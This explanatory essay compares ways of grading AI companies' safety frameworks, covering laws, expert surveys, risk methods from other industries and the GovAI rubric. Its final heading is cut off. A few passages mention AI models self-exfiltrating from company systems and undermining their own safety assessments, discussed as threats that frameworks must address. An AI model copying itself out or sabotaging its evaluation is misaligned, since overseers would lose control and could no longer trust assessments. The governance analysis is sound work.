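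The word "describes" in SB 53 makes full marks even easier to get. A company must describe how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and "We consult outside experts where appropriate" is a description, though a very weak one. The California Legislature acknowledged the law's limits in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where it wrote that it intended to create more transparency but that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

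SB 53 is stricter about whether a company follows its own framework. The company must comply with it and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Violations can bring fines. A three-day delay to a round of evaluations, like Anthropic's, could be a violation, while a company that had promised only to test its models "periodically" would have no deadline to miss. Careful lawyers may therefore advise companies to promise less, and a grader who checks only for compliance would reward companies that did. New York could reduce this problem, because its regulator can write further rules, including new publication requirements.

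The EU Code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art" to keep its standard from becoming outdated. But Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out that neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies how to determine what is state-of-the-art or how to resolve disagreements among experts. One of them, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code. They argue that companies' current practices can't settle the question alone, and that a measure should qualify if it is technically feasible, proportionate to its burden, and open to independent scrutiny. They want the AI Office to make formal assessments, using evidence from scholars, civil society and independent experts. Where the AI Office hasn't made one, a grader who uses the Code still has to find out what experts consider good practice.

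## Using expert surveys as the standard

Surveys can show what experts consider good practice. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The survey took place in spring 2023, before any company had published a safety framework. The paper defines AGI as AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and it calls the companies "AGI labs". The researchers hoped the answers would help best practices emerge, which standards bodies and then legislators could adopt.

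### The 2023 survey

The team, all from GovAI, invited 92 people and got 51 replies. They chose people for their expertise, judging by publications and jobs, rather than at random. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, with some counted in more than one group. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, 30 of them compulsory. The scale ran from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), with an "I don't know" option. The statements came from labs' existing and planned practices, the literature, and conversations with experts. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement.

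Nearly everyone agreed with nearly everything. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and under 5% disagreed. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices. These are the five with the highest average scores and the five with the lowest:

| Practice | Mean (−2 to +2) | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98% |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98% |
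| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 98% |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.80 | 98% |
| Hire outside "red teams" to attack the model | 1.76 | 98% |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.90 | 73% |
| Notify people the model will harm | 0.89 | 56% |
| Let other labs scrutinize the model | 0.72 | 59% |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | 57% |
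| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42% |

A low score doesn't necessarily mean opposition. Only 6% of respondents disagreed with notifying the people whom a model will harm, while 22% said they didn't know. Avoiding big jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16%.

Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed more strongly overall (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). This is hard to reconcile with their results by statement, since a simple average over all 50 statements is about 1.4 for both lab staff and academics. The groups seem to differ more in which practices they favored than in how strongly they agreed overall. Lab staff agreed less than the others with pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9) and with notifying a government before deployment (0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0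 for civil society). But they agreed much more strongly with letting other labs scrutinize their models. None of these differences was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with groups this small.

Respondents also suggested 50 more practices. Only two, an internal review board and a "merge and assist" clause, came from more than one person. Under a "merge and assist" clause, a lab would stop competing with a rival close to AGI and help it. Other suggestions included protecting whistleblowers, setting "red lines" in advance, and tracking how well a lab's models can automate AI research. Several of these now seem like obvious things to look for in a framework.

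### From survey statement to grading criterion

Stelling and colleagues write that many of their 65 criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey. The criteria come from risk management in other industries, so the survey is additional support for them and not their source. Comparing the survey's wording with that of the criteria shows how much a grader has to add to the survey.

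In the survey, 98% of respondents agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The nearest SaferAI criterion is narrower. It calls for outsiders to look for risks that nobody has yet identified, and for the company to explain why the outsiders have enough time, access and expertise. No company scores above 10% on looking for unknown risks before deployment, whether it uses its own staff or outsiders. A company could follow the survey's recommendation by hiring an external red team to test for known dangers and still score almost nothing on this criterion. The stricter criterion may well be right, but the 98% agreement doesn't support its extra requirements, because respondents weren't asked about them.

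In the survey, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The SaferAI criterion requires a pause if the company cannot bring its safeguards up to the level it has set for that degree of risk. Suppose a model can help design a pathogen, but the company's security and filters meet that level. The criterion would let the company continue, while the survey statement might require it to stop, depending on what "sufficiently" means.

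**Risk officers and board committees.** The survey described a chief risk officer as a senior executive responsible for risk management. The SaferAI criterion adds that the officer needs sufficient resources. The SaferAI study also has a close match for the survey's board risk committee, a permanent committee that oversees the lab's risk management. The two practices had almost identical support in the survey (1.38 and 1.39), yet the board committee counts for 2.5% of a company's overall SaferAI score and the risk officer for about 0.8%. Stelling and colleagues set the weights by judging each practice's importance themselves. They could hardly have taken the weights from the survey, because its results don't show which practice reduces risk more.

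### Asking about effects

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts whether measures would work, since someone can think a lab should do something without thinking it would make much difference. They contacted 303 experts and got complete answers from 76. The experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

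Three measures did best on both questions: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (70–91% of experts agreed this would be effective, depending on the risk), risk assessments before deployment (70–86%), and third-party audits before deployment (62–87%). Almost two-thirds put audits in their top ten. Experts were less confident in measures that rely on a company's internal processes, unless someone independent oversees them. This can help a grader decide whether an internal safety committee deserves as much credit as an outside audit.

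Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for more than half of their measures, including whistleblower protection, which appeared in that survey only as a respondent's suggestion. Whistleblower protection became one of their eight priorities, with 66–75% agreeing that it would be effective. A rubric based only on the 2023 survey's original 50 statements would have left it out.

The survey answers don't show how much risk a measure removes. An expert who thinks audits would prevent half of all biological catastrophes and one who thinks they would prevent a twentieth could both "strongly agree" that audits are effective. The top-ten question is better in this respect because respondents have to choose between measures. Respondents also had to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Several complained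 that these were big "ifs". A grader can't assume any of them when reading a voluntary framework, so the percentages probably overstate how well the measures work as companies actually adopt them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that asked experts for numerical estimates. It was a Delphi study, run in late 2025, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to have catastrophic results by 2030. Assuming organizations and governments continued as they were, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. Assuming "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

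This suggests the experts expect mitigation to help but not to be enough. The survey doesn't show which mitigations a grader should look for, because the panel judged them as a package. It is more useful for deciding which risks a framework should cover. Power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment were among the five risks that stayed above 10%, and most safety frameworks don't cover them. However, the study counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a risk could qualify on economic damage alone. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated to real frequencies.

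A narrower study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Participants also estimated the risk under different mitigation scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A grader can compare estimates like these with a company's risk tolerance, which is impossible with answers like "somewhat agree". But this approach takes a lot of work for a single type of harm, and it would be much harder to apply to something like a board committee,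 whose effect on risk is indirect.

### How much agreement is worth

Alaga and colleagues include expert opinion in the GovAI rubric as one of three indicators of whether a framework would keep risk acceptable. They rank it below empirical evidence, because experts may be biased and even a consensus would be only weak evidence that a framework works. Schuett and Anderljung, who co-wrote the rubric, also worked on the 2023 survey, so they are unlikely to be dismissing surveys out of hand. Alaga and colleagues also point out that the best framework might look nothing like current best practice. It might, for example, forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe, in which case a company that did everything on the experts' list would still fall far short.

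The wording of the 2023 statements makes the consensus look stronger than it is. For example, 97% agreed that labs should take "adequate measures" against espionage, but few people would probably disagree with that. The experts could all agree and still differ on whether a particular lab's security is good enough, which is what a grader has to decide. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that abstract wording probably raised agreement, but they call this "a feature, not a bug" because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support. That is reasonable for starting a discussion about standards, but a grader needs those details to judge a framework.

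Neither survey deals adequately with costs. Respondents to the 2023 survey could support all 50 practices without saying what a lab should give up to adopt them. Uuk and colleagues say that agreeing a measure would work is not the same as endorsing it, because they didn't fully consider costs or wider effects. This matters most for expensive measures such as pausing, which a company is likely to oppose mainly because of the cost, not because it doubts that pausing would reduce risk.

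The experts also come from a fairly small community. Only 8% of the respondents to Uuk and colleagues' survey worked in industry, about half the share they had aimed for. Dreksler is an author of both surveys. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led the 2023 grading of six companies, answered the 2023 survey and is an author of the Delphi study. Malcolm Murray of the SaferAI team is also an author of the Delphi study. As with the GovAI rubric and the EU Code, this overlap makes agreement between the surveys weaker evidence.

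Opinions can also go out of date. The 2023 survey had no statement about setting capability thresholds and tying safeguards to them, which is now the central idea of most frameworks. Treating internal use of a model as seriously as external release ranked 45th out of 50. A grader who relied on that ranking would give little weight to internal use, which SB 53 now requires large developers' frameworks to cover.

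Graders have little to go on besides expert opinion. Alaga and colleagues say that scientific evidence will often not exist yet, and that evidence from other fields may not carry over to AI. For example, nobody can run a controlled trial to test whether having a chief risk officer prevents catastrophes. Without expert opinion, graders would mostly have to rely on their own opinions, which come from fewer people and are no less biased.

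That seems right, but it supports using surveys mainly to find omissions. If 98% of experts, about half of them lab staff, say that labs should test for dangerous capabilities, a company that doesn't test for them owes its readers an explanation. It can't easily dismiss the demand as coming from people who have never worked in a lab. But readers can learn very little from this agreement about whether another company's tests are any good.

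Experiments should take priority over expert surveys where they are possible. Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much access to language models improves people's skills in a biology lab, and the Forecasting Research Institute had people predict the results. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from the forecasters influencing each other.

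The choice of experts also matters. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked whether labs should adopt a general risk management framework such as ISO 31000, an international standard used in many industries. This was the highest share for any statement. They partly blame their own wording, but they also recommend that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

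## Borrowing criteria from aviation, nuclear power and finance

Older industries have spent decades working out how a careful company manages danger, so a grader can also take criteria from them. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) recommends this over devising new methods from scratch. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapted the older methods to AI, and the SaferAI study turned that adaptation into criteria.

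### The risk-management cycle

Campos and colleagues start from a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, which found the same five steps for managing risk in most industries. A company plans, which includes assigning roles and deciding how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies risks, analyzes how likely and how serious they are, treats them with safeguards, and monitors whether the safeguards work.

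For AI, Campos and colleagues rearrange these steps into four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They move the decision about acceptable risk into the analysis part because the units for measuring risk may depend on the type of harm, such as dollars for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. They give governance its own part because AI has little regulation and its risk management is new.

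A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept. In aviation, the regulator sets this limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that in British nuclear power, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

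Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance for AI too. Until they do, companies should set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms in other industries. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability, a severity and a period of time. For now, Campos and colleagues would accept a verbal description of a scenario with a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

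### From a tolerance to a safeguard

No test of a model can directly show a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, so the company has to work out the steps by which the model's abilities could lead to harm and estimate each one. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this with event trees, which work forward from an initial event to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. The company can then use the results to choose a threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI) and a matching threshold for a key control indicator (KCI).

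Here is how one pair might work. All the numbers are invented.

1. **Tolerance.** The company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model enables a cyberattack costing over $500 million.
2. **Risk model.** Each year, 20 criminal groups try to use the model for such an attack. A group must get past the safeguards, break into a large company, and then do that much damage.
3. **KRI threshold.** The model scores 60% on a test of hacking skills. Experts think a group with full use of such a model has a 10% chance of breaking in, and that 5% of break-ins cost over $500 million. Each group that gets past the safeguards therefore has a 0.5% chance of success. If all 20 got past, the yearly risk would be about 10%.
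4. **KCI threshold.** To bring 10% down to 1%, the safeguards must stop nine groups in ten.
5. **Safeguards.** The company adds filters, identity checks and monitoring until no more than one in ten test teams, with the skill and time of a real group, can get past them. If it can't achieve this, it puts development on hold.

Any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. If a stronger model doubled the chance of a break-in to 20%, the safeguards would have to stop 19 groups in 20, or the company would have to accept a 2% risk. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice a company can mainly vary how capable its models are.

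The test in step 3 also has to correspond to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts which tasks a model would have to complete to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company, then using those tasks as the test.

The example covers only misuse through the company's own service. Thieves who stole the model's weights could remove the filters, so the company would need another KCI threshold for security. In their own fictional example, Campos and colleagues pair a 60% score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, with a particular level of security against theft. They also want KCIs for assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model capable of causing harm won't do so. One possible KCI is the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer. In early 2025, however, no assurance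 process could give strong guarantees for large language models.

Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company nearing a release date will feel pressure to compromise.

### Who decides and who checks

Many of the governance practices are standard in finance and among listed companies. A senior manager "owns" each risk and makes decisions about it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the risk owners but doesn't own any risks, because that would create a conflict of interest. A board committee oversees senior management, and internal auditors report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check. External auditors add expertise that the company may lack.

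These arrangements need some adjustment for AI. Listed companies in the United States must disclose the risks they face, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people with no connection to the company. Campos and colleagues therefore want AI companies to also disclose the risks their products pose to society.

### From four parts to 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues turned the four parts into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score.

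| Dimension | Criteria | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Known risks, the search for unknown ones, models of how harm could occur |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | Risk tolerance, paired thresholds, commitments to pause |
| Risk treatment | 21 | Safeguards, evidence that they are sufficient, continued monitoring |
| Risk governance | 20 | Risk owners, advisers, audit, board oversight, culture, transparency |

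Stelling and colleagues, for example, use three increasingly strict criteria to assess whether a company states its risk tolerance. The first requires at least a description in words, the second adds a numerical probability, and the third requires numbers for both probability and severity. Two more criteria cover whether the company consulted the public or regulators and whether it justified accepting more risk than other industries do.

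The checklist's first criterion requires a company to state clearly and explicitly the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The company may use the same tolerance for every area and may express it as a scenario. Meta scored 75% on this criterion with a list of outcomes it must try to prevent, including widespread economic damage from scams. The list omits how likely an outcome must be for Meta to consider the risk too high, so it isn't a complete risk tolerance by Campos and colleagues' definition. The criterion is therefore more lenient than the principle behind it.

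Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark" rather than a description of what AI companies do or could achieve today. They set the standard this high because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries. A low score therefore shows how far a framework is from that ideal, but the company may still have done as well as anyone reasonably could.

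### Comparing frameworks with international standards

International standards are another way to borrow from older industries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops its standards by consensus and reviews them every five years. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with several international standards. These include ISO 31000 on general risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. Campos co-wrote the memo, so it is not independent support for the SaferAI approach.

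Frameworks and standards both give senior people responsibility for risk, involve outsiders, tie decisions to assessment results, and provide for updates. They differ more in how they do these things.

| Step | Standards | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | A broad process that also considers the limits of current knowledge | Mostly a list of risks chosen in advance |
| Setting criteria | Likelihood and consequences of harm | Mostly capability thresholds, with little explanation of how they were chosen |
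| Analyzing risk | Several methods, leading to an estimate of risk | Mainly tests of models, with an unclear link to risk |
| Treating risk | Reasons for each safeguard, then an assessment of the remaining risk | Lists of safeguards, often without a plan for applying them |

A framework's thresholds may not be comparable with one another. Anthropic had one fourth-level threshold for chemical and biological weapons and another for automated AI research, but nothing showed whether the two represented the same amount of risk.

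The memo suggests several practices that frameworks could adopt from the standards. Guide 51 calls for assessing risk both before and after applying safeguards, which Microsoft already does. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that relies on the analysis of a similar device must first examine how the differences could lead to harm. Meta and Anthropic also compare a new model with others to decide how much testing it needs, but it is unclear whether they examine the differences this carefully.

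The standards could in turn take some practices from the frameworks, such as quick tests that trigger deeper ones, channels for reporting serious incidents, stress-testing by outsiders, and gradual release. The standards were written with earlier kinds of AI in mind, and reviewing them every five years is slow compared with how often Anthropic revises its policy.

A grader who borrows from the standards must also choose a definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while ISO 14971 defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The ISO 14971 definition suits safety frameworks better, since a company could manage every threat to its own objectives and still endanger the public.

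### Whether the methods transfer

The main objection is that nobody can supply the numbers. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), estimates have to rely mostly on modeling and expert judgment because there have been few incidents. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies and governments. In the invented example, the company would know its model's test score, but a government would probably know more about how many criminal groups were active.

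*Certified Safe* (2024) contrasts frontier AI with medicine. The US drug regulator has an office of statisticians who check the methods used in drug approvals, but frontier AI has not produced comparable data. The paper allows that better methods may come. *Dark Speculation* (2025) is more pessimistic. Fields such as medicine and workplace safety have established models of how often things go wrong and how badly, but with frontier AI people may not be able to imagine all the relevant events. If so, more data about familiar dangers would not solve the problem.

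AI systems are also harder to analyze than most machines. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) favors borrowing the nuclear industry's method but warns that AI systems adapt to new contexts and that their workings are hard to understand. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* adds that an AI system might actively undermine its own assessment.

False precision is also a danger. Suppose 20% of the break-ins in the example, rather than 5%, would cost over $500 million. The yearly risk would then be about 4%, four times the tolerance, but the company would still meet its KCI threshold and appear safe.

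Campos and colleagues reply that companies accept some level of risk whether or not they state it. Their choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance, but most outsiders can't tell what it is. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes it easier to notice if a company later weakens its standards.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues inferred a rate of one biological catastrophe a century from Anthropic's early policy. If Anthropic had had to publish that rate, it might have reconsidered the threshold. This is a good argument for stating a tolerance, but doing so doesn't help a company find out whether it is staying within that tolerance. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a key control indicator (KCI) threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

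Engineers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Nobody can test a new aircraft for 114,155 years, so they combine estimates for its parts. This is harder for AI because many of the steps depend on attackers, whose numbers and methods change, or on model behavior that nobody understands well. Cybersecurity is probably one of the easier areas. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues describe a step-by-step method that researchers have applied to nine cybersecurity risk models. There are no relevant historical data for loss of control.

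Governance practices should transfer more easily, because a company can appoint a risk officer or hire auditors without estimating any probabilities. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak because companies haven't adopted existing practices, while risk analysis may be weak partly because the methods it needs haven't been developed yet. A grader can therefore reasonably penalize a company more for lacking an internal audit than for lacking a numerical risk tolerance.

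Graders could also borrow from fields that plan under deep uncertainty. *Open Problems* mentions robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures. It is largely untested for frontier AI, but the company in the example could use it to check whether stopping nine groups in ten would still be enough if its experts were wrong about the damage.

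## The GovAI rubric: effectiveness, adherence and assurance

Alaga and colleagues started from the purpose of a safety framework, which is to keep risk acceptable, and worked out what could prevent that. Criteria borrowed from aviation or finance, by contrast, describe what careful companies in those industries do. Alaga and colleagues credit an earlier, simpler proposal by Titus in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024).

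### Titus's nine criteria

Titus was responding to a request for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The criteria come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks and from a blog post by ARC Evals, which had helped Anthropic write its framework and later became METR. Titus then checked both frameworks against each criterion.

| What a framework should do | What Titus found in the two frameworks |
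|---|---|
| Cover the full range of catastrophic risks | OpenAI tracked persuasion and promised to watch for unknown risks; Anthropic did not mention persuasion |
| State how much risk the company accepts, by likelihood and severity | Neither did |
| Define capability levels clearly and quantify thresholds | Both used vague phrases, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" |
| Explain in detail how the company will test models | Anthropic gave details on autonomy but far fewer on misuse; OpenAI gave a mock scorecard but no full list of tests |
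| Commit in advance to particular mitigations at each threshold | Both did |
| Choose mitigations that work | Neither was cautious enough |
| Set up governance that makes the company keep its commitments | Both made a start, but Anthropic's exception for emergencies may have weakened its promises |
| Provide for regular updates | Both did |
| Publish most test results and methods for riskier models | Anthropic promised to share results where possible; OpenAI did not promise to publish its scorecards |

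Stelling and colleagues list these among criteria proposed but not applied. This is true only in the sense that Titus gave no scores.

Readers can't check the sixth criterion, whether the mitigations work, by looking for a passage in the text, as they can with most of the others. OpenAI's framework defined a "critical" level of autonomy partly as a model's ability to copy itself out of the company's systems despite current security. If a model reached that level, OpenAI promised to add enough mitigations to bring the risk back down to "high". Titus objected that a model able to escape makes all the other mitigations useless, so a company shouldn't train or keep a model that comes close to this level. The flaw was in the plan itself, so clearer drafting would not have fixed it.

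Titus thought this criterion was perhaps the most important and the hardest to judge. Alaga and colleagues put it first and separated it from the question of whether the company will keep its promises.

### Seven criteria and 21 indicators

The GovAI rubric has three categories. Effectiveness covers credibility and robustness, adherence covers feasibility, compliance and empowerment, and assurance covers transparency and external scrutiny.

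| Criterion | Indicator | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Credibility** | Causal pathways | Do the threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards lead to acceptable risk, on reasonable assumptions? |
| | Empirical evidence | Is there evidence that the measures work? |
| | Expert opinion | Do relevant experts think the framework would keep risk acceptable? |
| **Robustness** | Safety margins | Would the measures be enough if the risk were somewhat worse than expected? |
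| | Redundancies | If one measure fails, does another cover for it? |
| | Stress testing | Has anyone tried to find out how the framework might fail? |
| | Revisions | Does the company regularly review and update the framework? |
| **Feasibility** | Commitment difficulty | How hard are the commitments to keep? |
| | Developer competence | Does the company have the skills to keep them? |
| | Resources committed | Has the company set aside enough money and staff? |
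| **Compliance** | Ownership | Does someone in particular have responsibility for each commitment? |
| | Incentives | Do staff have good reasons to comply? |
| | Monitoring | Does anyone track compliance? |
| | Oversight | Does a body such as the board supervise it? |
| **Empowerment** | Access to resources | Do the people who implement the framework get the time, money and computing power they need? |
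| | Autonomy | Can they do the work without interference? |
| **Transparency** | Clarity | Does the company state its commitments clearly and concisely? |
| | Comprehensiveness | Is there enough detail for someone else to replicate the company's approach? |
| | Rationale | Does the company explain its choices? |
| **External scrutiny** | Expert review | Do independent experts examine the framework? |
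| | Safety audits | Do outside auditors check whether the company follows it? |

A framework can be credible without being robust. For example, a filter that stops every known way of misusing a model may make a framework credible today, but the framework is not robust if users could get past the filter with a new technique and the company has no second safeguard.

The adherence criteria cover different reasons a company might break its commitments. Feasibility is about whether the company can keep them, and compliance is about whether its staff have enough reason to. Empowerment is a separate criterion because even a motivated and competent safety team will fail if it can't get computing time for its tests.

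The paper's summary table repeats the question for comprehensiveness under clarity. The discussion in the text shows that the question for clarity should be whether the company sets out its commitments clearly.

The grader gives each of the seven criteria, rather than each indicator, a letter grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). A lower grade means there is more room for improvement or the effort falls further short of what the stakes require. Alaga and colleagues also give a formula for an overall grade and suggest surveys, Delphi studies and audits as grading methods.

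### Why the three categories are separate

Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help someone make nerve agents, and to block any such help it finds. It has the staff to do this and always does it, and an outside auditor confirms this in a public report. Adherence and assurance are both excellent. But the company never tests for help with biological weapons or hacking, so the framework does not address most of the danger.

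A company can also fail on adherence by breaking a sensible commitment in a way that outsiders can easily see without inside access. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish such results.

If only assurance fails, the public may be safe but have no good reason to believe it. A company could follow an excellent internal policy but publish only a page of generalities about it. Outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a company that published the same page and had no policy.

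Averaging the grades would hide these differences. The first company might get a respectable overall mark because it does very well on five of the seven criteria, even though it fails to achieve the framework's purpose.

The distinction also matters when a company hires reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from reviews of whether the framework is adequate. Anthropic and G42 had both committed to compliance reviews by then. A good result from a compliance review should raise the grades for adherence, but not the grade for credibility.

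### Grading an invented framework

Here is the part on biological weapons from the framework of an invented company, Larkfield.

> Before we release a model, we will measure how much it helps people with no training in biology to plan the production of a known pathogen. If people using the model score at least 20 percentage points higher than people who have only a search engine, we will classify the model as High Risk. We will not release a High Risk model until our filters block at least 95% of harmful requests in a test by experts. Before training ends, we will secure the model's weights against theft by any attacker, including the most capable states. The Head of Safety decides whether a model meets these requirements. The chief executive may overrule the decision where appropriate and will inform the board within 30 days. We will publish a summary of our test results with each release.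 We may invite outside experts to review our tests. We will review this policy every year.

The middle grades need some interpretation. In the grades below, B means only minor gaps remain, C means the policy addresses the criterion but leaves at least one serious gap, and D means it barely addresses the criterion. An F means the policy contains nothing that earns credit.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason | Inside information that could change the grade |
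|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | C | There is a measurable threshold and a measurable safeguard, but no reason to think that either number keeps risk acceptable | Data from the trials and from attacks on the filters |
| Robustness | D | Larkfield will review the policy yearly, but there is no safety margin, no backup for the filters and no stress test | Records of internal exercises |
| Feasibility | D | Keeping out the most capable states is probably beyond any AI company at present | Security staff, budget and results of simulated break-ins |
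| Compliance | C | One person clearly owns the decision, but the board may hear of an override only after release | How often the chief executive has overruled the Head of Safety, and what earns staff a bonus |
| Empowerment | D | The Head of Safety can lose any argument with the chief executive, and there is no mention of a budget | Staff numbers, access to computing power and interviews with the team |
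| Transparency | C | The commitments are clear, but there is too little detail to repeat the tests and no explanation of the numbers | Almost none |
| External scrutiny | F | "May invite" commits Larkfield to nothing, and there is no audit | Existing contracts with outside reviewers |

Credibility was the hardest to grade. Even if a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, people can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones. Larkfield might also ban people who keep trying, but it hasn't promised to.

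The test also has two gaps. It covers only people with no training, which could make the model look too safe, since a trained biologist using it might be more dangerous. It could also make the model look too dangerous, because it covers only planning, and a person who can write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. A grader can't tell from the policy which gap matters more, so credibility gets a C and not a D, though another grader could reasonably disagree.

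The main robustness problem is that the threshold has no safety margin. If a model really adds 22 points but a small trial shows 17, Larkfield would release it with no special safeguards. If the threshold were 10 points, the same error would do no harm.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. If Larkfield told the board about an override before release and replaced "may invite" with "will hire", compliance might rise to a B and external scrutiny to a C. Neither change would improve the filters, so the credibility grade would stay the same.

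### What the text can settle

Transparency is the only criterion that a reader can judge almost entirely from a framework's text, because it is a quality of the text. For external scrutiny, the text shows what the company has promised, and published reviews may show what it has done. The text also shows some aspects of robustness, such as safety margins, but not whether the company has tested its own procedures.

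Graders often need information from inside the company to assess credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Alaga and colleagues think audits would help most with these four criteria. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and there are no standardized audits.

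A grader who has only the text must therefore decide how to treat what a company doesn't mention. Larkfield may have a large safety team with plenty of computing power, in which case its D for empowerment is wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept this kind of error because they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. That works for a study of what companies commit to, but less well for the GovAI rubric, because how empowered a safety team is doesn't depend on whether the company has written about it. A range, such as "D from the text, possibly B", would be more honest than a single letter. Leaving the grade blank would also be honest, but it would let a company avoid a bad mark by publishing less.

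Outsiders can judge revisions fairly well by comparing versions, and the evidence suggests they should give companies little credit just for updating their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI progress compared with 2020–2024. The next version dropped the figure and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

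These figures leave out 173 new commitments, so they don't show that frameworks became weaker overall. A company may also have good reason to drop a rule that didn't work. Zhu used language models to do the first pass of the coding and to check it, with no second human coder. Even so, Larkfield's promise to review its policy every year is poor evidence of robustness, because the company could use each review to loosen the policy.

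### Criteria that pull against each other

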